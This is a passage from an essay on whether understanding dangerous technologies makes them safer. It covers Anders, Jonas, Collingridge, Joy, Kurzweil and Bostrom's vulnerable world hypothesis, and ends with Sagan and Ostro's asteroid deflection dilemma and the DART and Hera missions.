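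A sensible objection is that people can discuss a technology without discussing its physics. Sagan's readers needed no equations to see that starvation after a nuclear war would be terrible. Arendt could reply, much as Lewontin did to Sagan, that those readers still have to take the difficult part on trust. But ordinary language seems adequate for deciding whether to risk a nuclear war. Her worry is more serious for a technology whose makers cannot explain in words why it behaves as it does. She offered no policy and asked people only "to think what we are doing".

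Anders thought that imagination and feeling failed before speech did. Hiroshima left him in a stupor for several years. According to Aphelis, when he could write about it, he concluded that people could no longer clearly understand what they were able to make. He called this the *Promethean gap*, after the Titan who stole fire for humanity. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* describes it as a gap between production and imagination that makes it harder for people to feel responsible for what they do through technology. Christian Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, adds that Anders found similar gaps between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience.

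A driver who runs over a dog may feel awful for a week, while a technician who fits valves to missiles that could kill a million people may go home in a good mood, even if he knows the exact number of likely deaths. So knowing the effects of a technology, which Sagan hoped would restrain people, might leave them unmoved.

Anders developed the idea in his "Theses for the Atomic Age". He wrote them as a discussion paper for students at a 1959 seminar in Berlin, according to the editor's note in the Spanish edition, *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. In a passage reprinted in *Fear of AI is nothing new*, he called people "inverted Utopians" because they produce things they cannot picture, whereas ordinary utopians picture a world they cannot produce. His remedy was deliberate fear, and the Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him telling readers to force themselves to feel as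 much fear as the danger deserves and to frighten their neighbours too.

But people often act well on numbers that they cannot picture. An engineer can make a bridge strong enough without imagining its collapse, and an insurer can cover house fires without grieving over each one. Anders could answer that laws and employers make these people act on the numbers. Nothing comparable forced governments to act on the estimates of deaths in a nuclear war, and they went on building warheads.

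Anders's remedy is harder to defend. He wanted people to fear the weapon itself, whoever held it, but someone who spreads fear cannot choose how others will respond to it. Fear of a German bomb was one of the main reasons physicists urged the American government to build its own.

### When forecasts fall behind

Jonas thought foresight fell behind because of how modern technology works. *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) starts with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at people who plough the earth and net sea creatures. The Greeks could assume that the sea would always have more fish. The consequences that mattered morally mostly came soon and close by, so a good person needed only the kind of knowledge available to everyone.

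The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and into the distant future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that no earlier one has faced, and past experience is a poor guide. Jonas therefore argues that people have a duty to know the consequences of their technology, but that they cannot fully meet it, because their ability to predict lags behind their technical knowledge. For example, a chemist can find out in a week whether a new pesticide kills beetles, but finding out how fifty years of spraying affects a river may take the full fifty years.

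Jonas summed up the problem as "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee", and over our power to judge. He thought ignorance of the ultimate consequences was itself a reason for restraint, though he did not oppose research. He proposed the rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also pointed out that future people have no vote or lobby, so even an accurate forecast about them may carry little political weight.

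Jonas later sharpened this idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which has a section called "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis". He argued that when the stakes are high enough, a bad forecast should count for more than a good one. Above all, nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, as *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books quotes him. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of making everyone rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who compared only average outcomes might accept the gamble if the riches were great enough, but Jonas would refuse it however great they were.

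But doing nothing can have a bad forecast too. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet with particles that reflect sunlight. This could conceivably ruin the rains on which billions of people depend, but without it warming could become uncontrollable. A rule that favours the worse forecast would then forbid both choices. Jonas could reply that he meant only credible threats to humanity as a whole, which would exclude most fears about most inventions. Where both choices carry such a threat, however, people still have to compare the probabilities. His rule gives clear advice only when refusing the gamble just means going without some benefit.

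Jonas changed his mind about how much fear could help. In 1972, he thought it worked for imminent dangers but failed for the distant ones that mattered most. Later, he recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people use fear to discover what they have to protect. According to an introduction to his talk *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped people would believe his warnings and act on them, and so prevent what he predicted.

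It is hard to judge experts by their earlier forecasts, because a warning that worked and a false alarm both end without a disaster. Sometimes we can tell them apart by checking whether anyone acted on the warning. Kuwait's oil fires burned for months without causing the cooling that Sagan had predicted, so his warning was a false alarm.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold together. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge's summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. This problem does not depend on any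 special weakness in human wisdom.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Later generations knew about both, but they had built their cities around the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that technologies grow to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes that people also acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it is.

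Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless, so he recommended *corrigibility*, which means preferring options where people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. He admitted that these options usually cost more.

Croy objects that the advice brings back the forecasting that Collingridge rejected. Money for detecting and correcting errors is limited, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the errors might be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge answered that people can judge a technology's flexibility by looking at the technology alone, without knowing how it will affect the world.

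The history of CFCs suggests he was partly right. Whatever harm a refrigerant turns out to do, it is easier to correct if the gas breaks down within weeks than if it stays in the air for decades. Chemists could have made that comparison without knowing anything about the ozone layer. But they could not have worked out from it how much extra to pay for the safer gas, so Croy's objection still holds on that point.

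Croy's own solution relies on the fact that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone could have forecast those of petrol cars in 1908. When people know very little about a technology, he suggests developing several versions, at least some of them easy to correct, and narrowing the choice as they learn more. Research on effects is then valuable because finding a problem a year earlier gives people another year in which change is still easy. But the plan works only if people can still correct the first mistake, as a company can by ceasing to make a refrigerant but not by withdrawing a recipe that people have already read.

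## The case that some discoveries cannot be made safe: Joy and Bostrom

The American computer scientist Bill Joy expected recipes of this kind to become one of the main dangers of the twenty-first century. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, expected them soon.

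### Weapons made from knowledge

Joy thought genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms) would let a small group or even one person cause a disaster, because they would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. By contrast, nuclear bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century tended to be large. He wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of" the new technologies, and called the danger *knowledge-enabled mass destruction*.

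He also worried that the products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a virus can keep spreading, and so could a tiny machine that built copies of itself. If the machine and all its copies each made another every hour, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, and the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon.

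Joy rejected the idea of building defences. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living world, as an immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. He thought defences against engineered organisms and robots would come too late and have side effects as dangerous as the threats themselves. The only realistic option he saw was *relinquishment*, which meant choosing not to develop the most dangerous technologies. He proposed to do this by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

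Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. As he explained it, these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer never creating them. He admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from ordinary work. People would lose some privacy, and scientists would have to follow a code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it.

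Joy's argument depends heavily on the claim that knowledge alone is enough to use these technologies. Someone who has read a virus's genome still needs equipment, supplies and a lot of laboratory skill, and the authorities can control at least some of these. Joy also gave little reason to think that every defence is as dangerous as the threat it guards against. Air filters, for example, can't be used to start an epidemic. He thought a breakthrough to machines that assemble almost anything from molecules was likely by about 2020, but nobody has built one. However, laboratory equipment tends to get cheaper and easier to use, so knowledge may come closer to being enough.

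### How much to give up

Kurzweil shared most of these fears. In *Promise and Peril*, he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were impossible (Kurzweil, 2000). But he objected to how much Joy wanted to give up. He argued that nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts across all technology, so there was no single project to close. Abandoning bioengineering would mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments. He also argued that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise to people such as terrorists.

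Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs instead of whole fields. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a machine that can copy itself in the natural environment. They could also leave the copying instructions out of any self-copying machine, so that it had to fetch them from a secure central server. If the machines began to multiply out of control, the operators could presumably stop sending instructions. He acknowledged that this wouldn't work for living things, which carry their own instructions in their DNA.

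Kurzweil also had more faith in defences than Joy did, and cited computer viruses as evidence. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that antivirus measures had kept the damage below 0.1% of the benefits of computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and thought this strengthened his case. He argued that people release nonlethal viruses more readily and others work less hard to stop them, so a deadly virus would meet a much stronger response.

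The comparison still seems weak. Average damage is a good measure when no single attack can be ruinous. The owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore the files from a backup, but nobody can do that for an infected person. A stronger response may also come too late for the first million victims.

By 2005, the two men agreed about at least one case. In a *New York Times* article, partly reprinted by Boing Boing (2005), they called it "extremely foolish" to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had just reconstructed. They argued that making the virus from its genome would be difficult, but easier than making an atomic bomb from its design, because it required no plutonium or enriched uranium. In a passage on the Foresight Institute's website, they called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop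 defences. They ended the article by comparing un-publishing the genome to gathering horses back into a barn (Politech, *Publishing 1918 flu virus code is "weapon of mass destruction"*).

### True information that does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave such dangers a name. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that causes harm or helps someone to cause it. He listed many types, and four are especially relevant to dangerous technology:

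- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal virus.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable reader can work out the details.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many known facts matters most. If defence experts talk mainly about viruses, an attacker may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon.
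- A *development hazard* comes from progress in a whole field. For example, physicists who studied particles out of curiosity laid the foundations for the atomic bomb.

These types call for different precautions. Database managers can leave out a genome, but it is much harder to stop people from having an idea. A clumsy attempt to hide something can create an attention hazard, since an attacker may infer that the hidden information is worth finding.

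Attention hazards also apply to safety research. Bostrom accepted that studying a danger might do more harm than good, because anyone with a good idea will be tempted to share it. He expressed only the hope that such research reduces risk on balance, writing that "one likes to believe" it does.

He reasoned similarly about military research. Suppose a country is far ahead of its rivals but can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons. If it invents faster, its rivals will soon copy the new weapons, so its lead won't grow and both sides will get more destructive weapons sooner. The country would be safer if it advanced only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

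Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since ignorance can be more dangerous. He did not recommend general censorship, and he warned that secrecy has often served special interests. He described two opposite policies, deciding which fields to promote or impede and defending free inquiry almost without exception, but didn't choose between them. He called it "an open question whether more knowledge is safer".

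### The black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if an invention were too dangerous for any of the usual precautions. He compared inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than caution. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, since "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

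Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

To keep the discovery secret, Szilard would try to persuade other physicists not to publish anything that led towards it, as the real Szilard did with fission. Few of them would stop unless he told them why, and then more people would know the secret.

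Suppose he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It would have to shut university departments without fully explaining why in public. The physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Sooner or later one of them would boast about the secret or publish it in protest, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves.

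Secrets are hard to keep because any one person who knows them can reveal them, and small chances add up across people just as Hawking's yearly risk added up over time. If 200 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

Once people knew how to make the bomb, the government could seize batteries and ban glass, but people would hide some batteries, and broken glass would lie around for decades. Bostrom expects that extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who were just curious would destroy many cities. Even if civilization collapsed, the survivors would remember how to make the bomb.

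Understanding would do little good here. Sagan wanted citizens to know about the dangers they faced, but a full explanation of this one would tell them how to cause it. Physicists could look for a defence, but there may be none that lets a city survive a nuclear explosion, however well they understand it. A rough warning might be safer, though it would still show people where to look.

Bostrom built these difficulties into the story, so it isn't evidence of how likely they are. It does refute the view that understanding a technology always makes it safer, since the most destructive methods could logically be easy. Physicists could not have known before they investigated fission that a bomb would need rare materials.

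### The exact hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world has moved far enough from what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*.

A world in this condition has three features:

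1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when they think their security is at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

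Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He says this share of deaths is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. World output fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to ask when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in government.

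Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Easy nukes are an example of a *Type-1 vulnerability*, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. If only one in ten of them could build the bomb, 800 cities might be at risk. A weapon that is harder to make could be just as bad if a single use did more damage, such as a germ that took five semi-skilled people a year to produce but could kill billions.

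In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to strike first without retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where nobody can detect a missile launch. Each side might then attack for fear that the other would, even if both preferred peace.

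A *Type-2b vulnerability* comes from many small actions that each benefit the person who takes them but together could devastate civilization. Bostrom's example is a planet where burning fuel, as drivers do, would cause warming of 15° or 20°C rather than about 3°C.

The last kind, a *Type-0 vulnerability*, is a hidden flaw that makes an invention devastating even if nobody intends harm. Before the first atomic test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, they calculated that another bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the error was in the second calculation and not the first. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns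 the Earth into an exotic form of matter, though he considers this extremely unlikely.

More knowledge would help most with a hidden flaw, because the danger comes from not knowing about it. Even then, the people who discovered the flaw would need to stop everyone else from going ahead. Climate science is essential for dealing with global warming, but each driver can know the science and still prefer to drive. In the submarine case, war could become more likely if each side learned where the other's submarines were. With easy nukes, more knowledge could help attackers more than anyone else.

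Hawking hoped that people would become wise enough to handle their power. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the potential attackers, might cut the risk of a Type-1 disaster by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, and the number could be anything from one to 1,000, depending on the invention. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the old number of attackers was enough and the new one is not, which is true for only a small part of that range.

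Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require states to have extremely effective *preventive policing*, which stops attacks before they happen, and the world to have a way to make states cooperate. He illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that films them continuously while software looks for suspicious acts. He thinks some of these measures might have to be in place before anyone discovers the dangerous technology, because there might be only hours or days to respond afterwards.

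### Antidotes in the urn

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that inventions are not independent draws from Bostrom's urn. A cheap vaccine can make a dangerous germ much less of a threat, so the colour of one ball depends on which others people have already drawn. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, a civilization that stops drawing will never find it. Such a civilization will also remain exposed to natural disasters that technology might have prevented.

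Bostrom had anticipated much of this. He wrote that vulnerabilities can open and close, and that the period of danger from easy nukes would end if someone found an affordable way to limit the damage. He also rejected a general halt to research, since he counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He and the critic disagree mainly about whether every danger has an antidote that would arrive in time. The critic reasons that black balls must be rare, and infers that an antidote almost certainly exists. But useful inventions, however numerous, don't help against a particular weapon unless at least one of them works against it.

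The critic also argues that research on a wide front makes it more likely that people will discover a danger and its antidote at the same time. This is true, but the effect may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance that the black ball comes before the antidote is 50%. If they draw ten at a time, there is about a 9% chance that both come in the same handful, so the chance that the black ball comes first falls to about 45%. Even discovering the antidote at the same time may not be enough. If it is a vaccine, for example, factories still have to make it and people have to take it.

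Drawing faster has a clearer benefit because it shortens the wait for a defence, but it also makes the weapon arrive sooner. The same problem applies to Deutsch's case for faster research.

### Who watches the police?

The critic's other main objection is that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have caused some of the worst disasters in history. Under the Khmer Rouge, by the critic's figures, the Cambodian state killed nearly 20% of its population. A world government would have to keep its power, so it would be tempted to crush dissent and suppress any invention that threatened its rule. It might develop terrible weapons for its own use. If a bad group took it over, there would be no other country to resist it or offer refuge.

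The critic adds that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many states that could tax pollution subsidize fossil fuels instead, because the people who gain from the subsidies are well organized.

Bostrom names many of the same dangers. He agrees that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government could become a "single point of failure". He counts rulers who kill huge numbers of their own people as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. One safeguard he suggests is to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the surveillance system, and to give access only to the information needed. He admits that the designers might make mistakes, or other governments might copy the system without the safeguards.

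He also argues that refusing to build such a system may not keep people free. After losing a few cities, a frightened public might accept a much harsher system than careful designers would have built in calmer times. This is a fair point, but it assumes that the carefully designed system would stay limited once people panicked.

Bostrom says he has not shown that surveillance or world government would be desirable overall. He claims only that the chance of a black ball is one reason in their favour, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is. The critic has given a strong reason against them. Since nobody can estimate either risk well, the argument doesn't justify building a panopticon now. It better supports narrower measures that Bostrom also recommends, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. The critic, too,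 thinks moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could help.

### Protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, a middle course between relinquishing whole fields and letting research run freely. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protections arrive before the dangers or at least soon after. This fits well with Kurzweil's support for narrow limits and defensive research.

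The policy can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still matters. Suppose a weapon carries a 1% chance of catastrophe in each month before a defence arrives. If the defence arrives 24 months after the weapon, the total chance is about 21%. If researchers delay the weapon by six months and the defence still arrives on its original date, the chance falls to about 17%.

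Bostrom rejects the argument that a scientist has no reason to hold back because somebody else will do the work anyway. If her work doesn't bring the discovery forward, he argues, it is a waste of time, and if it does, stopping would delay the discovery. But he accepts that delay can't solve a lasting problem, such as a weapon that will always be much easier to use than to defend against.

To follow the policy, people need to know which research is protective before they see the results. Bostrom allows for this by giving the balls in his urn different textures, so that people can partly guess a ball's colour by touch. He thinks some cases are obvious. He would discourage work on biological weapons and on laser enrichment, a method that could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce, and would encourage disease monitoring and better air filters. But he calls the general task difficult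 and cites Collingridge, who thought people rarely foresee a technology's harms while the technology is still easy to change.

The critic doubts that governments can control dangerous research well. Nobody working on quantum mechanics in its early years could have known how it would affect the risk of nuclear war. Research on making vaccines cheaply might also make germs cheaper to produce. Even where the danger is clear, as with using lasers to enrich uranium, companies that wanted the method for power stations would obey a ban, but a state that wanted bombs might not. Bostrom could reply that such a state would have to develop the method itself, because it would have no company's results to copy or steal.

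Even a fairly accurate regulator would make many mistakes if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects are dangerous, and the regulator stops 80% of them but also stops 20% of the rest. It would stop 8 dangerous projects and 18 others, and one of those 18 might have produced a defence against a dangerous technology. Stopping all 26 could still be worthwhile if the 8 were harmful enough.

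The critic therefore prefers to fund beneficial research rather than ban dangerous research, since most technology does some good and a mistaken grant usually does less harm than a mistaken ban. This seems right when the grant goes to an air filter that doesn't work, but not when it goes to a project that creates a more dangerous virus to prepare a vaccine against it. Such a project could get funding because it is labeled "protective", and cause a disaster if it goes wrong.

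Defences are probably easiest to judge when they work without anyone having to create the threat, and when they work against many threats at once. An air filter meets both conditions, because it removes germs whether or not anyone has identified them and gives an attacker very little help. Work whose benefits depend on discoveries decades away is much harder to judge. Sometimes protection and attack require the same ability, so nobody can develop one without the other.

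## Asteroid deflection: a defence that is also a weapon

Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth may also be able to push a harmless one onto it, a problem that writers now call the *deflection dilemma*. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for charitable donors, traces the worry to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s, but Carl Sagan made it famous in the 1990s.

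Sagan usually defended science, but he and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, opposed building this protective technology, at least for the time being. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) supported a survey to find dangerous asteroids but opposed developing ways to deflect them until astronomers found one that was going to hit Earth. The idea of an armada of rockets ready to launch did not reassure them. Finding asteroids, learning to deflect them and keeping rockets ready are separate decisions, because a country can stop after either of the first two.

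### Three thousand deaths a year

Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 km wide would be large enough to cause a global catastrophe. It would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people, mostly through starvation or disease. They assumed that such impacts happen about once every 500,000 years and kill 1.5 billion people, a figure they called highly uncertain. The average is then

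1,500,000,000 deaths ÷ 500,000 years = 3,000 deaths a year

Asteroids kill no one in almost every year, but the average can be compared with other causes of death. Smoking killed about 3 million people a year at the time, a thousand times as many. Sagan and Ostro recognized that the end of civilization might be a different kind of disaster from millions of separate deaths. But they thought anyone who took this view should also compare asteroids with other unlikely catastrophes, such as a form of HIV that spreads through the air.

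They considered the proposed survey, called Spaceguard, a reasonable precaution. Six telescopes around the world would find more than 95% of the threatening asteroids at least 1 km wide within 30 years, for $300 million. Morrison says in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that even Teller, Sagan's opponent over nuclear winter, agreed that a survey should come first. Sagan and Teller disagreed about the next step, because Teller wanted to test nuclear defences against asteroids.

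### The break-even point

One impact in 500,000 years is a yearly chance of 2 in a million, or 1 in 5,000 per century. Even if a ready deflection system removed this hazard completely, it would raise the total risk if it added a yearly chance of more than 2 in a million that someone would cause an equally deadly impact.

To meet this standard, each of five countries with such a system would have to keep its yearly chance of catastrophic misuse below 0.4 in a million, or less than one failure in 2.5 million years. Sagan and Ostro thought no guarantee could be that strong. They pointed out that Hitler had ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive, so a leader of an industrial state could want mass death even at home. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the odds of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period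 at about 1 in 10,000, and reasoned that misuse was almost certainly more likely.

But nobody has measured the chance of misuse, which Sagan and Ostro called "unknown but probably much higher" than the natural risk. The calculation shows only how unlikely misuse has to be. It also counts only extra harm, so if someone would have killed a billion people with another weapon anyway, the asteroid system hasn't added to the risk.

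### Decades of warning

Sagan and Ostro's other argument depends less on guesses about misuse. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, so a survey would probably identify a dangerous one many decades before it hit. People could then build the means to deflect it, probably more cheaply and safely than they could today. Sagan and Ostro concluded that "we lose almost nothing" by waiting.

Decades of warning also change the break-even point. The yearly chance of 2 in a million applies when nobody knows where the asteroids are. Suppose astronomers find 95% of the large ones and calculate that none of these will hit in the next century. Only the other 5% could then hit without warning, so the yearly chance of a surprise impact is 0.1 in a million, leaving comets aside.

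A deflection system built in advance helps only against unexpected asteroids, because there would be time to build one for any other. It would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of misuse by more than 0.1 in a million, a twentieth of the earlier threshold. The survey thus greatly weakens the case for building a system in advance.

Morrison retells Sagan's story about Camarina, an ancient city in Sicily. The citizens drained a marsh to improve public health, and their enemies then crossed the dry ground and wiped them out. In Bostrom's terms, the policy of developing protection first failed because the protection created a new danger.

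### A catalogue for attackers

The survey also carries some risk. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids around 1 km wide that crossed the Earth's orbit. Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these per century would come close enough for anyone to steer it into the Earth. One of the best candidates was 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect in 2070.

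They thought there were about 2,000 such asteroids in total. A complete catalogue would therefore provide twenty times as many candidates, or roughly one every five years. The survey Sagan and Ostro supported would remove one of the main obstacles to the attack they feared.

A public asteroid catalogue would also help people watching for an attack, since many countries would presumably track an asteroid as it came close. Sagan and Ostro doubted that countries would share all their data, or that anyone would pay to look for nuclear explosions 300 million km away. An attacker might also use the asteroid to hide the explosions. Still, a state that could reach and move an asteroid could probably run its own search, so keeping the catalogue secret might hinder the watchers more than the attacker.

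Sagan and Ostro's greatest concern about the survey was public fear. Within a generation, astronomers might map the orbits of more than 30,000 asteroids at least 100 metres wide. Thousands would pass closer than the Moon before anyone found one on course to hit Earth. People might become more anxious than when they knew nothing and demand defences against threats that did not exist. To prevent this, they proposed accurate forecasts and public education.

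In February 2025, astronomers briefly gave 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, a roughly 3% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Further observations all but ruled this out within days. Many people heard about the asteroid, but no government responded by building a standing defence. We can't tell from one false alarm how people would react to dozens, or to one that lasted for years.

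### Would anyone choose an asteroid?

Founders Pledge argues that Sagan overstated the danger because asteroids make poor weapons. A large one could devastate the attacker's own country. The attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid, could use it only once, and would have trouble hiding it. Founders Pledge quotes a 2002 study by RAND, an American research organization, which found that small asteroids with the force of nuclear weapons would be available within a month or two. The study also found that an attack would take months at best. By the time the asteroid arrived, the political dispute that prompted the attack might have changed completely.

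These points apply best to governments with ordinary military aims. Sagan and Ostro also worried about people who wanted indiscriminate murder, such as a religious fanatic trying to hasten the Day of Judgment. Founders Pledge replies that such people would find a contagious germ much cheaper. Founders Pledge also admits that armed forces sometimes develop weapons of doubtful military use, as the Soviet Union did with some of its biological weapons.

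The existence of cheaper weapons is a strong but incomplete reply. A germ weapon might fail, and Sagan and Ostro knew of no way other than asteroid deflection for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilization. The 100-megaton war in Sagan's nuclear winter study involved about 1,000 warheads, whereas three 20-megaton bombs would supply the explosive power that Sagan and Ostro calculated for deflecting the asteroid 1991 OA.

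Founders Pledge also argues that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, because an attacker has to make it hit Earth while a defender only has to make it miss. It adds that defenders could push a redirected asteroid away again. Sagan and Ostro agreed that aiming was harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Defenders would also have to launch in time. If they had only months, they would need a system ready to launch, which Sagan and Ostro wanted to avoid.

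We can use invented numbers to see how much these obstacles matter. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone who can move a large asteroid wants to kill a billion people. Suppose also a 1 in 100 chance that this person chooses an asteroid over other weapons, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody stops the attack. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1 in a million. On these figures, a system that removed the whole natural hazard would be worth having, but one that protected people only from the 0.1 in a million chance of a surprise would not.

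An attacker who sabotaged a deflection mission would not need to aim an asteroid at Earth. Founders Pledge imagines a doomsday cult that hacks into and disables a mission to deflect an asteroid already on course to hit Earth. Such sabotage would cancel the benefit of deflection but create no new danger, because the asteroid would have hit anyway without the mission.

Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may grow if people settle other planets. A colony on Mars would be closer to the main asteroid belt and would not suffer the climate effects of an impact on Earth. But Founders Pledge expects a society that has settled other planets to have faster and more precise weapons than asteroids.

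### What DART showed

NASA tested deflection for the first time on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. Dimorphos took about 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit before the crash, and about 33 minutes less afterwards.

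According to Stevenson's *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, the force of the collision alone should have shortened the orbit by about seven minutes. The rest of the change came from debris, which flew back the way the spacecraft had come and pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, as exhaust pushes a rocket.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since arrived to inspect the damage, IT-Online reports in *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Scientists had debated whether Dimorphos had a crater, changed shape or stayed the same. Hera's pictures show a crater that spans the asteroid's full width and flattens one side, while the rest looks much as it did before. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting the pair.

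These results are the best argument for testing the technology before anyone needs it. An engineer who ignored the debris would have underestimated the push by a factor of nearly five, and an asteroid with a different structure might respond differently. ESA wants to use Hera's measurements to make the method reliable enough to use in an emergency.

Sagan and Ostro could reply that, with decades of warning, engineers could run their tests after a dangerous asteroid was found. Sagan and Ostro recommended "herding" the asteroid with several small nuclear explosions and measuring its orbit after each one. Tests done before an asteroid is found are most useful if the warning would be too short for this approach.

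Uncertainty about how far a push will move an asteroid is also a bigger problem for an attacker than for a defender. If the asteroid moves five times as far as expected, it will usually just miss Earth by more, but an attacker who needed an exact change has probably failed. Hera's measurements will help defensive missions by making the effect easier to predict, but they could also help an attacker aim.

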